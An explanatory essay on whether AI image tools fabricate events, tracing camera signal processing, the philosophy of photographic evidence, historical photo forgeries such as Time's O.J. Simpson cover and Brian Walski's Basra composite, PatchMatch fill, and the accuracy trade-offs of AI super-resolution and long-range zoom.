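# Whether AI image tools fabricate events that never happened, and how this differs from conventional photo editing

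## How a photograph records an event, and what is in dispute

AI image tools alter photographs or produce new pictures using patterns learned from large collections of images. Phone makers and software companies now build them into everyday cameras and photo apps. People have altered photographs for almost as long as they have taken them, so some dispute whether AI tools do anything new.

A photograph might show twelve colleagues at a dinner under yellowish lamps. If an editor corrects the colour so that the tablecloth comes out white, the picture still shows who came. If the editor instead adds a thirteenth colleague, who was at home that evening, the picture shows a gathering that did not take place, and anyone who receives it as a photograph of the evening will believe that thirteen people came.

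Many real edits fall between these two, and people who know the tools well describe them in opposite ways. Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel phone camera at Google, defended the tools in WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?*, a radio discussion from January 2025. He said he remembers the joy and family of a holiday morning, not the coffee mug on the windowsill, so a picture without the mug matches his memory better. The presenter, Meghna Chakrabarti, described the same tools as a way to create a picture of something that never happened.

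Three questions underlie that exchange. The first is whether AI image tools fabricate events, meaning that they produce pictures of things that never happened, which someone then presents as photographs. The second is whether the tools do this without direction or a person chooses what the picture will show. The third is how this affects people's trust in photographs, including genuine ones. The answers determine whether the familiar defence that AI editing is "just like Photoshop" is correct, and they depend on what a photograph records.

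### From light to a saved file

A digital camera has to compute every picture it saves, so there is no untouched original to start from. Its sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electrical charge, and one photodiode usually corresponds to one pixel. A photodiode measures how much light arrives but not its color, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, typically in the pattern that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. The sensor's readings are called raw values. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) explains that they are linear: for a given exposure, twice the light produces twice the number.

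A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then turns the raw values into a finished picture within milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The processor subtracts the small positive reading that the sensor gives in total darkness. It fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, where the lens delivers less light. It then performs demosaicing. Each pixel has a value for only one colour, so the processor estimates the other two from nearby pixels that had the right filter. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates, and Delbracio and colleagues joke in a footnote that the naive consumer may be shocked to learn how much of the image is "made up".

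White balance comes next, and it removes the yellow cast of the lamps from the dinner photograph. The processor estimates how the lamplight registers in red, green and blue, then divides every pixel's three values by those three numbers. Suppose the estimate is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. A brightly lit patch of tablecloth with those readings becomes 1, 1, 1, which is white. A napkin in shadow, at 0.4, 0.25 and 0.125, becomes an even grey. Someone's tie, at 0.64, 0.1 and 0.05, becomes 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and stays red. Because the processor divides every pixel by the same three numbers, this step cannot add a guest to an empty chair.

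The later steps depend more on taste. Camera makers apply tables that map one set of colours to another, and Delbracio and colleagues report that groups of "golden eye" experts tune these tables by hand. Some makers sell the same camera with slightly more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* shows that three camera models pointed at the same scene produced three different sets of colours. Tone mapping reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 levels of brightness to the 256 or 1,024 that the output file can hold. The processor also reduces noise and sharpens edges. Finally, it compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG, and saves it with details such as the time, place and exposure. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw images, lists largely the same steps for today's conventional processors.

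A phone photograph can combine several moments. Many phones capture frames continuously while the camera app is open. When the user presses the button, the phone picks a frame close to that moment, aligns others with it and merges them. Google's HDR+ method, used in its Nexus and Pixel phones, combines two to eight frames. In an example from Delbracio and colleagues, five frames of 60 milliseconds each add up to an exposure of 300 milliseconds. If someone waves during that time, the hand appears in a different place in each frame, and a poor merge leaves a ghostly double edge. To reduce this effect, HDR+ relies more on the chosen frame wherever the others differ from it too much.

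People who call a photograph genuine cannot mean that it is unprocessed, because even the strictest recent attempt at an authentic file involves processing. Apple (2026) introduced a mode on its iPhone 18 Pro models in which the sensor cryptographically signs its readings and the company's servers develop them into a reference image that nobody can alter. Apple compares the file to a digital negative, but it still has to be developed. It is more useful to distinguish between kinds of processing. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) states that conventional steps shift colours and tones and are not designed to generate content, although AI modules in newer cameras can add detail that the sensor did not record.

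### Why photographs count as evidence

Despite this computation, people use photographs to settle arguments about what happened. On 4 January 1989, US Navy fighters shot down two Libyan MiG-23s over the Mediterranean. *Intention and Artifice* (Mitchell, 1994) recounts that Libya's ambassador to the United Nations called the planes unarmed reconnaissance craft, and that the dispute came to depend on the credibility of photographs. Even a skilled artist's drawings of the two planes would have settled nothing. The philosopher Robert Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, describes a common thought that traditional photography gives people a more secure way of finding out about the world than handmade pictures do.

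The film scholar Tom Gunning (2017), in *What's the Point of an Index?*, calls the widespread belief in photographic accuracy the "truth claim" of photography. A teaching handout, City Tech OpenLab's *Photography's "Truth Claim"* (2019), explains that if a photograph shows an object, that object must have been in front of the camera. The claim rests partly on indexicality, a term that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. An index is a sign with a physical connection to its object, as a footprint has to a foot. Light from the dinner guests physically caused the readings on the sensor, and for Gunning it makes no difference that a digital camera stores those readings as numbers. The truth claim also requires a photograph to look like its subject. The needle of a light meter is an index of the room too, but nobody could count the guests from it.

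Kendall Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984) gives the best-known account of what sets photographs apart from other pictures. Walton argued that seeing a thing is, in part, having visual experiences that the thing causes in a purely mechanical way. Objects also cause photographs mechanically, but they cause paintings in a more "human" way, through what the artist notices and believes. A painter at the dinner who wrongly believes that the director has come might paint her at the head of the table, while a photographer with the same false belief would get a picture of an empty chair. Photographs also record things that nobody meant to include, such as Walton's examples of stray chickens, facial warts and clutters of dirty dishes.

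From this Walton concluded that people who look at photographs of their dead relatives literally see them. Few philosophers agree. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, reply that seeing a thing requires a visual process that carries information about where it is in relation to the viewer. A mirror provides this information, but a photograph of a grandmother doesn't, because a viewer can carry it across the room and the image stays the same while her direction from the viewer changes.

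The objection does not affect the part of the theory that bears on evidence. Cohen and Meskin agree that photographs carry information about what they depict, and they compare a photograph to a thermometer, which would have given a lower reading if the room had been colder. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, is also unsure whether "seeing" is the right word, but still groups photographs with direct sight rather than with painting. He reports that Walton came to find the word "mechanical" unclear. In Walton's later version, a photograph depends on the objects in it even when the beliefs of the photographer and everyone else stay fixed.

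### Testing a picture part by part

Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the scene had been different, the picture would have been correspondingly different. If the woman at the end of the table had smiled, the photograph would show a smile. Drawings can have the same property. The philosopher Catharine Abell observes that someone may draw a mountain so carefully that every ridge on the paper corresponds to a ridge in the landscape. Someone may also sit before the same mountain and draw it from a stock formula, in which case the drawing need not depend on that mountain. Even the careful drawing depends on the artist's beliefs about the mountain, which is why Walton requires both counterfactual dependence and independence from belief.

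The same relation can be used to test each part of a picture separately. White balance passes, because if the red tie had been green, it would have come out green. Demosaicing also passes, because it estimates values from neighbouring readings in the same exposure, and the estimates would have changed along with those readings. An estimate can be wrong, for instance at a sharp edge, and still depend on the scene. The added colleague fails, because her part of the picture would look the same whatever had happened in that corner of the restaurant. Abell makes a similar point about painting over a photograph, which can break the dependence in the parts the paint covers.

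By this standard, copying a photograph doesn't break its connection to the scene. In the 1890s, *McClure's Magazine* printed a portrait of the young Abraham Lincoln, a halftone reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype (an early photograph on a metal plate). Magnus argues that a reader who can see Lincoln in the daguerreotype can also see him in the halftone and in a digital scan of it. The connection can survive many steps of processing, though it can be broken by a single step that doesn't depend on the scene.

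For a picture assembled from several photographs, the test has to cover the arrangement as well as the pieces. Magnus imagines cutting a funny hat out of one photograph and pasting it onto a photograph of Lincoln. The Lincoln part depends on Lincoln and the hat part on a hat. On Walton's view, the viewer sees Lincoln and sees a hat, but does not see Lincoln wearing one. Similarly, if the missing colleague came from a snapshot of another dinner, the picture would record her face accurately but falsely show her at the table.

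Magnus asked Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, for a historically accurate portrait of Lincoln in a funny hat. The result resembled Lincoln, and Magnus's own beliefs about Lincoln's face did not affect it. The face in the picture depended indirectly on Lincoln's, because the program was trained on photographs of him. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the picture would probably look different. By Walton's main criterion, the picture therefore seems to belong with photographs. Magnus thinks this conclusion is wrong but harder to rebut than one would expect.

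Magnus responds with another of Walton's criteria, the kinds of mistakes people are liable to make. Someone relying on a photograph may confuse a house with a barn because the two look alike, while someone relying on a written description may confuse a house with a horse because the words look alike. A program that works from text is prone to the second kind of mistake. When Magnus typed "Ehbruham Lynkon", he got a man who looked little like Abraham Lincoln. The criterion works well for pictures that start from typed words, but it applies less well to the eraser that Reynolds described to WBUR, where the user taps a piece of litter on a beach and the program fills the gap with sand.

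A picture is evidence of an event only in the parts that would have looked different if the event had gone differently. By this test, neither the generated portrait of Lincoln nor the patch of sand that replaced the litter is evidence of an event. The portrait depends on how Lincoln generally looked, and would be the same whatever he wore on a particular day. The patch depends on the surrounding sand and on what beaches usually look like, so it would be the same whether the litter had hidden more sand or a lost watch.

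### Staging, framing, timing and captions

Sceptics have long held that photographs never deserved this much credit. Walton opens his paper with their complaints that the process distorts, and that the photographer controls the result and can interpret or falsify. Joel Snyder and Neil Walsh Allen argued in 1975, in a passage quoted at the head of *The Old Question of Anthropology and Photography*, that the idea of a photograph as what we would have seen ourselves needs qualifying "to the point of absurdity". They have a point, since nobody at the dinner saw it as a flat rectangle with the exposure and colours of one phone.

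Staging is almost as old as photography. In 1840 Hippolyte Bayard, one of the medium's inventors, photographed himself posing as a drowned man. The picture records what was in front of the lens, a living man pretending to be dead, and the falsehood lies in what he invited people to conclude. Cryptographic signatures do not reveal this kind of deception. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) describes Apple's new mode as recording verifiable proof that nobody has altered an image, and an unaltered photograph of a staged scene would pass that check.

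A photographer can crop an empty chair out of a picture of a dinner, but everything left in the frame still comes from the room. Timing can also hide things, sometimes unintentionally. When Louis Daguerre photographed the Boulevard du Temple in Paris in 1838, the exposure was so long that moving carriages and pedestrians left no trace. The truth claim therefore lets a viewer infer that what appears in an unaltered photograph was there, but not that anything missing from it was absent.

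An exchange in the WBUR discussion shows how choosing when to take a photograph differs from editing it. Allison Johnson, a technology journalist at *The Verge*, had said that erasing the other tourists from a shot of an Icelandic waterfall makes it look as if the rapture had happened. Reynolds answered that he gets the same view of nature in solitude by going when he knows nobody else will be there. Chakrabarti pointed out that he had actually experienced that solitude. The two pictures might be hard to tell apart, but if a coach party had turned up at dawn, it would have appeared in the photograph Reynolds waited for, while the eraser would have removed it from the other.

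The objection Reynolds pressed hardest was that a photograph's meaning depends on its caption and context. After *The Verge* used Google's tool to add drug paraphernalia to a photograph, he replied that the same objects could belong to someone injecting prescribed medicine. Context also affects the meaning of real syringes in real photographs, but it does not settle whether there were any syringes in the room. Chakrabarti made a similar point when she distinguished the shifting meaning of a picture from the misrepresentation of facts.

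A genuine photograph with a false caption can still deceive people more thoroughly than a clumsy edit. But because its pixels depend on the scene, someone who doubts the caption can examine the shop signs, the uniforms or the direction of the shadows, and may find out where and when the picture was taken. The invented guest at the dinner can't be traced this way, because no detail of her, including the creases in her sleeve, came from that room.

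## What conventional editing does to a photograph

Without AI, an editor can recalculate the values of recorded pixels, move or copy pixels within the frame, or add pixels from another photograph. Adjusting the white balance, the mildest of these operations, removed the yellow cast from the tablecloth in the dinner photograph.

### Colour, brightness and contrast

Cameras apply white balance automatically, but an editor can redo it by hand. In a program such as Adobe Lightroom, the editor clicks on something in the picture that ought to be grey. The program then works out a multiplier, or gain, for each colour channel from the values of the clicked pixel, R₀, G₀ and B₀:

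R′ = (G₀ / R₀) × R,  G′ = G,  B′ = (G₀ / B₀) × B

Suppose the editor clicks on a grey card, and the file records its colour as red 120, green 100 and blue 80 on a scale from 0 to 255. That is too much red and too little blue for grey, so the program multiplies every pixel's red value by 0.833, its green by 1 and its blue by 1.25. The editor can later undo the change by dividing by the same numbers.

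| Part of the picture | Original values | After the gains | After undoing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey card | 120, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 100 | 120, 100, 80 |
| Red jumper | 180, 50, 40 | 150, 50, 50 | 180, 50, 40 |
| Bright sky | 150, 180, 230 | 125, 180, 255 | 150, 180, 204 |

The card and the jumper come back exactly, but the sky does not. Its blue value would have become 287.5, but the scale ends at 255, so the program saved 255. It saves every blue value from 204 upwards as 255, which photographers call clipping, and 52 different values become one. Rounding also loses a little information, though too little to notice in a print. For example, red values of 123 and 124 become 102.5 and 103.3, which both round to 103.

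The arithmetic works cleanly only on raw files. In a finished JPEG, the camera has already applied further nonlinear steps to the colours, and Afifi and Brown (2020), in *Interactive White Balancing for Camera-Rendered Images*, show that three simple gains leave much of the colour cast in place. They replaced the gains with a formula that also uses squares and products of the colour values, and learned its coefficients from a large set of badly balanced photographs paired with correct versions. Their method cut the mean squared error of the simple approach by about 55%, while the usual attempt to undo the camera's nonlinear processing first cut it by about 15%. An editing tool can therefore learn from other images without inventing anything. This one draws on thousands of photographs, but it only maps one colour to another, so no object from them can enter the picture.

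Adjusting exposure multiplies all three color channels by the same number. Photographers measure the change in stops, and a change of *s* stops multiplies the recorded light by 2 to the power *s*. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, adding one stop turns 0.1 into 0.2 and 0.3 into 0.6, and halving the results restores the original values. Values of 0.6 and 0.9 would become 1.2 and 1.8, but the program saves both as 1, so a cloud with some visible shape becomes a white patch.

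To raise contrast, an editor pushes values away from a middle grey, *p*, by a factor *g*:

v′ = g × (v − p) + p

With *p* at 0.5 and *g* at 1.5, a value of 0.7 rises to 0.8 and a value of 0.4 falls to 0.35. A tone curve is more flexible, because the editor draws the relation between old and new brightness freehand. Programs usually stop the curve from turning downwards, so that a brighter part of the scene never comes out darker than a dimmer part. Someone who has the curve can reverse it wherever it rises, but not where it is flat, because different tones have permanently become the same there.

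This loss can matter when a photograph is used as evidence, because an adjustment can remove a person from the picture even though it can't add one. Suppose a waiter at the dinner stood in a dark doorway, at a brightness of 0.08 against a background of 0.05. The contrast setting above pushes both values below zero and the program saves both as black, so a viewer can no longer tell whether the waiter was there.

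Dodging and burning apply the same arithmetic to chosen areas. In a darkroom, the photographer shines light through a negative onto paper, which darkens where the light falls. Dodging lightens an area, such as a face, by blocking some of the light with a piece of card. To burn an area, such as the sky, the photographer gives it extra light, which darkens it. Ansel Adams used both in his landscapes. In software, the editor paints a mask, *m*, that runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full change, and the program multiplies each pixel by 2 to the power *s* × *m*, where *s* is the change in stops. A one-stop dodge on a face raises its pixels from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the wall behind it unchanged.

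Anyone with the mask can reverse this too, except in clipped areas, but a viewer doesn't have it and so can no longer compare brightness across the frame. For example, two guests in identical grey jackets may seem to be wearing different ones.

### The darkened mugshot

In June 1994 the Los Angeles police released a mugshot of O.J. Simpson, the American football star charged with murdering his former wife and a young man. *Time* and *Newsweek* both put it on their covers. *Newsweek* ran it unaltered, while *Time* gave the artist Matt Mahurin a few hours to make a cover from it. *Time Magazine Draws Fire For 'Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (The Seattle Times, 1994) described darker skin and stubble, blurred facial contours and a lighter background. Mahurin also shrank the police identification numbers, according to *Time Magazine's O.J.: Art or Artifice?* (The Moscow Times). Shrinking the numbers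 goes beyond adjustment, but the darkening caused most of the anger.

Sheila Stainback of the National Association of Black Journalists asked why Simpson had to be darker, and thought the cover played into a portrayal of black men as menacing. The managing editor, Jim Gaines, replied in *Time* that neither the magazine nor the artist had intended any racial implication or suggestion of guilt. He had seen the cover as "an icon of tragedy", and wrote that he had never been so wrong about how people would receive a cover.

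*Time* did label the picture a "photo illustration" in small type on the contents page, but readers probably learned more from the cover of its rival, *U.S. News & World Report*. The Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ* recounts that the two covers stood side by side on newsstands, where anyone could see the difference. Merrill McLoughlin, co-editor of *U.S. News*, thought the public would probably have taken *Time*'s version for the real photograph if *Time* alone had used the mugshot.

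The cover did not fabricate an event. The police had arrested Simpson and photographed him, and his features on the cover still came from that photograph. Mahurin changed how Simpson looked and, for many viewers, how guilty he seemed. A picture can therefore derive almost entirely from its subject and still mislead, because viewers do not know how it was altered.

John Durniak, a former photo editor at *Time*, took a stricter view, saying, "The minute you touch it, it becomes a false image." Taken literally, his rule would make every photograph false, so it makes more sense as a warning to editors who already have a finished news photograph.

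### Moving and copying pixels

Photoshop's Liquify tool lets a retoucher push parts of a picture around. For each position in the new picture, the program takes the colour from a slightly different position in the old one. To slim a waist, the retoucher drags its edges inward, and the background stretches to cover the gap. Ralph Lauren admitted to "poor imaging and retouching" after one of its advertisements gave the model Filippa Hamilton impossible proportions.

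Retouchers are more likely to narrow a waist until it looks right than to narrow every waist by the same percentage. Women of quite different builds could then end up with much the same outline, and a viewer could learn little from it about any of them. If every waist were narrowed by exactly 10 percent, wider waists would still look wider, and a viewer who knew the percentage could work out the original widths.

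Cloning copies pixels from one part of a photograph to another. The editor marks a source point and paints somewhere else, and the program fills each brushstroke with pixels from a fixed distance away. A portrait retoucher might cover a spot with clear skin from lower on the cheek. The same brush can hide evidence, as airbrushes did before it. Stalin had political enemies airbrushed out of official photographs, and Farid (2015) remarks in *Photo Forensics* that dictators understood this as a way to remove people from history. In September 2013, the freelance photographer Narciso Contreras altered a picture of the Syrian conflict to remove a colleague's video camera, and the Associated Press stopped working with him when it found out.

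Copying within a single photograph can also make it show something that didn't happen. In August 2006 Reuters published a picture by the photographer Adnan Hajj of the aftermath of an Israeli attack in Lebanon, and bloggers soon showed that it contained extra smoke. In another of his pictures, of an Israeli fighter jet, someone had duplicated a flare so that the plane seemed to be firing several missiles. The jet and the original flare were real, but the jet had not fired those missiles.

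Copying one part of a photograph onto another leaves traces, because large areas of a natural photograph rarely match each other pixel for pixel. A detection program can search the image for the closest matches to each small patch, then flag any large area whose matches all lie the same distance away in the same direction. Barnes, Goldman and colleagues (2011) demonstrated this in *The PatchMatch Randomized Matching Algorithm for Image Manipulation* on a forgery made with a clone brush, using the same search method they had developed to fill holes in images automatically.

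### PatchMatch

*PatchMatch* (Barnes, Shechtman and colleagues, 2009) introduced that method, which cut the time needed to remove an object from minutes to seconds. Adobe built it into Photoshop CS5 as Content-Aware Fill. In one example from the paper, the user paints over a bird, and the program fills the gap with background from the rest of the photograph.

The program works with patches, typically squares of 7 by 7 pixels, one around every pixel. It first fills the hole with a rough guess. For each patch that overlaps the hole, it then finds the most similar patch outside the hole. Because neighbouring patches overlap, each missing pixel has several matches, and the program averages their colours. It repeats the search with the improved contents, working from a small, coarse version of the picture to finer ones.

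Searching for matching patches used to be the slow part. Matching every patch in a one-megapixel image against every other would take about a trillion comparisons. PatchMatch starts by assigning each patch a random partner. Each guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being exactly right, but with a million guesses, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is, and many others will be close enough to be useful.

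The program then uses each good match to guess matches for neighbouring patches. If a patch of brickwork matches another patch 200 pixels to its left, the patch beside it probably has a match at the same distance and direction, so the program tries that. It also tests random positions around the current best match, halving the search distance each time. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, each pass takes about ten random tests per patch, plus two suggestions from neighbours. Barnes and colleagues found that four or five passes were usually enough, so a patch needs about 60 comparisons instead of a million.

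The user can guide the filling by drawing lines it must follow, for instance to keep a roofline straight across the gap. But nobody can check the filling against what was behind the bird. In *A Greedy Patch-based Image Inpainting Framework* (2012), the software company Kitware says of a related method that there is typically no "right answer", and that developers usually judge the output by whether people find it realistic.

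Like the sand that replaced the litter on the beach, the fill depends on its surroundings, not on what was behind the bird. PatchMatch can also use only material from the photograph being edited, so it could not put a boat on an empty sea, whereas AI inpainting can draw on patterns from other images.

### Joining photographs

To put a boat there, an editor needs a picture of a boat. Compositing begins with a mask that separates the wanted object from its surroundings. Inside the object the mask has the value 1, outside it 0, and along soft edges such as hair something in between. The program mixes the two pictures according to the mask, α:

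result = α × foreground + (1 − α) × background

At the edge of a woman's dark hair, a mask value of 0.4 blends a foreground brightness of 60 with a wall brightness of 210 to give 150. But the edge pixels in the source photograph are already a mixture of hair and background. If she originally stood in front of a green hedge, some of the green will be copied with her hair, and the editor has to remove it or she will have a faint halo.

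After cutting out a figure cleanly, the editor still has to match its lighting to the scene. Suppose the lamp at the dinner hung to the left of the table, while the absent colleague's snapshot was taken with a flash from the front. Her face is too evenly lit, so the editor has to dodge one cheek, burn the other, and paint a shadow on the chair behind her. Outdoors the geometry is stricter, because the length of a shadow depends on the height of the sun. A two-metre-tall man casts a two-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, but a shadow of about three and a half metres when it is at 30 degrees.

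Camera height has to match as well. When a photographer holds the camera at eye level on flat ground, the eyes of everyone of about the same height fall on the horizon line, near or far. A figure photographed from a balcony won't fit among them. The editor also has to match the blur and the grain. Farid notes that convincing fakes used to take considerable time and skill, but by 2015 photo-editing software let almost anyone with a computer make them.

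### Composites of events that never happened

A famous picture from the American Civil War shows General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback in front of his troops at City Point, Virginia. His head sits at a strange angle, and his uniform is from a different period. Researchers traced the picture to three photographs. The head was Grant's, but the body and horse came from a photograph of another general, Alexander McDowell McCook. The men in the background were Confederate prisoners captured at the Battle of Fisher's Hill in 1864.

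Another composite, circulated in 1950, showed Senator Millard Tydings in a conversation that never took place with Earl Browder, a leader of the American Communist party. People believe it contributed to Tydings's defeat that year. For a brochure in 2000, the University of Wisconsin at Madison added a black student, Diallo Shabazz, to a photograph of white football fans, using a picture taken a year later. Officials said they had spent the summer looking unsuccessfully for a photograph that showed the university's diversity.

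The war photographer Brian Walski made a subtler composite on 30 March 2003. That day, he had taken about 300 pictures near Basra for the *Los Angeles Times*, showing British troops in combat and Iraqi civilians fleeing. According to *Digital Deception* (Johnston, 2003), he felt that none of them captured the day. On his laptop, he joined the left side of one frame to the right side of another and sent the result to Los Angeles with 12 ordinary photographs. The composite showed a British soldier gesturing to a crowd of civilians to take cover, and the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Hartford Courant* both ran it on their front pages.

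An employee of the *Courant*, looking through the pictures for a friend, noticed that some of the crowd seemed to appear twice. The paper's photography editor, Thom McGuire, had missed this while editing about 500 pictures on the Sunday night. He told Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, that he magnified the image about 600% before calling Los Angeles. The director of photography there first thought a satellite glitch must have caused the duplication. After Walski admitted what he had done, the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed him and printed the composite beside the two originals. Its *Editor's Note* said he had wanted to improve the composition.

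Walski's front-page photograph showed, as a single moment, a scene that no one at the bridge had seen. He combined frames because he wanted the soldier from one instant and the crowd from another, and some people appear twice in the result. In his defence, he arguably invented very little, since the soldier and the civilians were at the same place within moments of each other. Phones also merge frames routinely, but they do so to get a cleaner record of one moment.

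In early 2004, while John Kerry was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, a composite photograph spread online that showed him sharing a speaker's platform with Jane Fonda, the actress whom many veterans resented for her support of North Vietnam. Snopes identified the two source photographs in *John Kerry* (2004), and they were taken more than a year apart. Ken Light photographed Kerry at a rally in Mineola, New York, on 13 June 1971, and Owen Franken photographed Fonda in Miami Beach, Florida, in August 1972. The forger added a caption and a false Associated Press credit, which made the composite look like an old news photograph.

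Kerry and Fonda had attended the same rally in 1970, and a genuine photograph shows them in the audience, several rows apart. The forgery turned that weak connection into a joint appearance. Light still had his negative, on a roll he had filed away in 1971, and could show that Fonda was not in it. Even so, Light reports in *Photo of John Kerry and Jane Fonda is a fake* that one website claimed she had been there and someone had edited her out.

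The people who passed the picture on also made choices. Ted Sampley, a campaigner who ran a website for veterans against Kerry, told a reporter that he had suspected a fake at once and kept the picture off his site (Mail & Guardian, 2004). He then sent it to six friends without telling them not to publish it.

Conventional tools can therefore fabricate events, and people used them to do so long before AI. In these composites, though, someone had to choose each false element. Photoshop could not supply an image of Jane Fonda, so the forger had to find a photograph of her, cut her out, place her beside Kerry and write the caption. Content-Aware Fill automated a small part of this work by selecting the bits of background that replaced the bird once the user had chosen to remove it.

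## Software that fills in detail the camera did not record

A photograph of the dinner might show a name card at the far end of the table as a small grey smear. Brightening the smear or raising its contrast would not make it easier to read. Reconstruction software estimates the detail that a blurred, dark or low-resolution recording leaves uncertain. Phone makers sell it as "enhancement" or "AI zoom". Content-Aware Fill changed only the area the user had painted over, but reconstruction can replace fine detail across the whole frame. It may produce a crisp card with a name on it, but whether the name is right depends on how much of the lettering the sensor recorded.

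### One reading, many possible scenes

Engineers call this kind of task an inverse problem. They write a recording as

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the scene in full detail, y is the numbers that the sensor recorded, and A is whatever the camera did to the light, such as blurring it or averaging it over large pixels. Calculating y from x is straightforward, but reconstruction works backwards from y to x, and many scenes can fit the same recording.

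Suppose a single sensor pixel covers a square of four finer pixels and records their average as 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with no noise. All four pixels could be 100. The left pair could also be 160 and the right pair 40, which would make a vertical edge, perhaps the upright of a letter. If the top pair were 160 and the bottom pair 40, the edge would be horizontal, but the average would still be 100. About 8.75 million different combinations of whole-number pixel values average exactly 100.

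Four numbers are enough to describe any such square: its average, the difference between its left and right halves, the difference between its top and bottom halves, and the difference between its two diagonals. The sensor recorded only the average, which stays the same however the three differences change. Software that draws an edge therefore has to get those differences from somewhere other than the recording.

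It gets them from a prior, which is an assumption about which scenes are likely. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the recording:

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

The left side, P(x | y), is the probability of a scene x given the recording y. All 8.75 million squares fit the reading equally well, so P(y | x) is the same for each, and only the prior P(x) makes some more probable than others. Older enlargement methods assume that neighbouring pixels have similar values, which makes the results blurry. A neural network learns a far more detailed prior from many photographs, and can put eyelashes or brickwork where the recording has a smudge.

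Real photographs usually limit the possible detail more than this example does, because neighbouring pixels also carry information. A roofline crosses hundreds of sensor pixels, and their combined values show its position quite precisely. A letter on a distant number plate may cover only three or four pixels, so the software could draw a different letter that is still consistent with all of them.

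### How much a long zoom records

Digital zoom crops the middle of a frame and enlarges it, which leaves fewer recorded pixels to make the picture from. Google lists a 48-megapixel telephoto camera with 5x optical zoom for the Pixel 11 Pro, and a maximum zoom of 120x. Going from 5x to 120x enlarges the picture 24 times in each direction, so the phone uses only 1/576 of the frame's area, or about 83,000 pixels (roughly 333 by 250). Masud and colleagues give 12 megapixels as the resolution of most current smartphone cameras. A finished picture of that size has 144 pixels for every one the sensor recorded in the cropped area.

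The same arithmetic applies to other phones. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which zooms to 100x, also has a 48-megapixel 5x telephoto camera, and Samsung's *Galaxy S26 Ultra* page lists a 50-megapixel one.

| Phone and zoom | Share of the frame used | Pixels recorded per frame | Pixels in a 12-megapixel picture for each one recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 11 Pro, 30x | 1/36 | 1,330,000 | 9 |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, 100x | 1/400 | 125,000 | 96 |
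| Pixel 10 Pro, 100x | 1/400 | 120,000 | 100 |
| Pixel 11 Pro, 120x | 1/576 | 83,000 | 144 |

Even these counts overstate the detail the camera recorded, because each sensor pixel measures only one colour. At 120x, a single frame holds one reading for every 432 colour values in the finished picture. Samsung warns in the small print for its own 100x Space Zoom that "accuracy of results is not guaranteed."

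### Merging frames to gather more data

A phone can recover some of the missing detail without inventing it by taking more pictures. Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* describes a burst of frames in which the natural shake of the user's hand moves the camera slightly between frames. These shifts can be smaller than a sensor pixel, and each one gives the software a new set of pixel averages.

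Suppose a row of four fine pixels has the values 0, 80, 20 and 60. Sensor pixels twice as wide record 40 and 40, so a single frame shows plain grey. If the photographer's hand then shifts the camera's view by one fine pixel, a sensor pixel covering the middle two records 50. If the software can also use the fact that the first fine pixel is black, perhaps because it belongs to a dark border, it can calculate the rest. The first reading gives 80 for the second pixel, the shifted reading gives 20 for the third, and the remaining reading gives 60 for the fourth. The software recovers the pattern without drawing on photographs of other scenes, and a different row would have produced a different result.

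Noise limits the method. If the first reading had been 41 instead of 40, the answers would have been 82, 18 and 62, so an error of one level in the reading becomes an error of two in each answer. Phones average many frames to reduce such errors, but no number of frames can recover detail that the lens blurred away before the light reached the sensor.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro relies on merging frames for zoom up to 30x. Beyond that, the phone still captures several frames, but then uses generative AI to "rebuild the distant image with new, detail-rich pixels". Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) describes this as a break with Google's earlier methods, which combined frames and exposures in elaborate ways but worked from captured data.

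### Why sharper pictures contain more invention

The example of the sensor pixel that read 100 also helps explain why developers accept invented detail. Suppose the scene is either a square whose left half is 160 and right half is 40, or its mirror image, with equal probability. A model trained to minimise squared error will output 100 everywhere. Whichever scene was there, this is off by 60 at every pixel, a squared error of 3,600, and the result is a grey blur that looks like neither scene.

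Another developer might train the model to produce squares that look like real ones, so it has to draw an edge. Half the time the edge is right and the error is zero. The other half, every pixel is off by 120, for a squared error of 14,400. The average squared error is 7,200, twice that of the blur, and the viewer can't tell from the sharp picture whether the edge is right.

Whatever the numbers, software that picks at random from the scenes that fit a recording, in proportion to their probability, has twice the expected squared error of software that outputs their blurry average. In 2018 Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli named the general conflict the perception-distortion trade-off and proved that beyond a certain point a restoration method can make its output look more natural only by making it less accurate. In 2024 Regev Cohen and colleagues proved a related limit for hallucination, which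 is that restored pictures statistically indistinguishable from real ones carry at least twice the uncertainty of the original problem. Better training cannot remove these limits, but more data from the scene can loosen them.

Masud and colleagues describe the same choice in practice. Researchers on super-resolution, which enlarges pictures and adds detail, used to train their models to match the original pixels and got blurry results. They have since moved towards training that rewards realistic appearance. One widely used model, Real-ESRGAN, exists in both versions. Its developers first trained it to match pixels. They then trained it further alongside a second network that learns to tell its output from real photographs, adjusting the model until the second network had trouble doing so. In one portrait that Masud and colleagues enlarged, this further training caused the model to turn a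 brown eye green.

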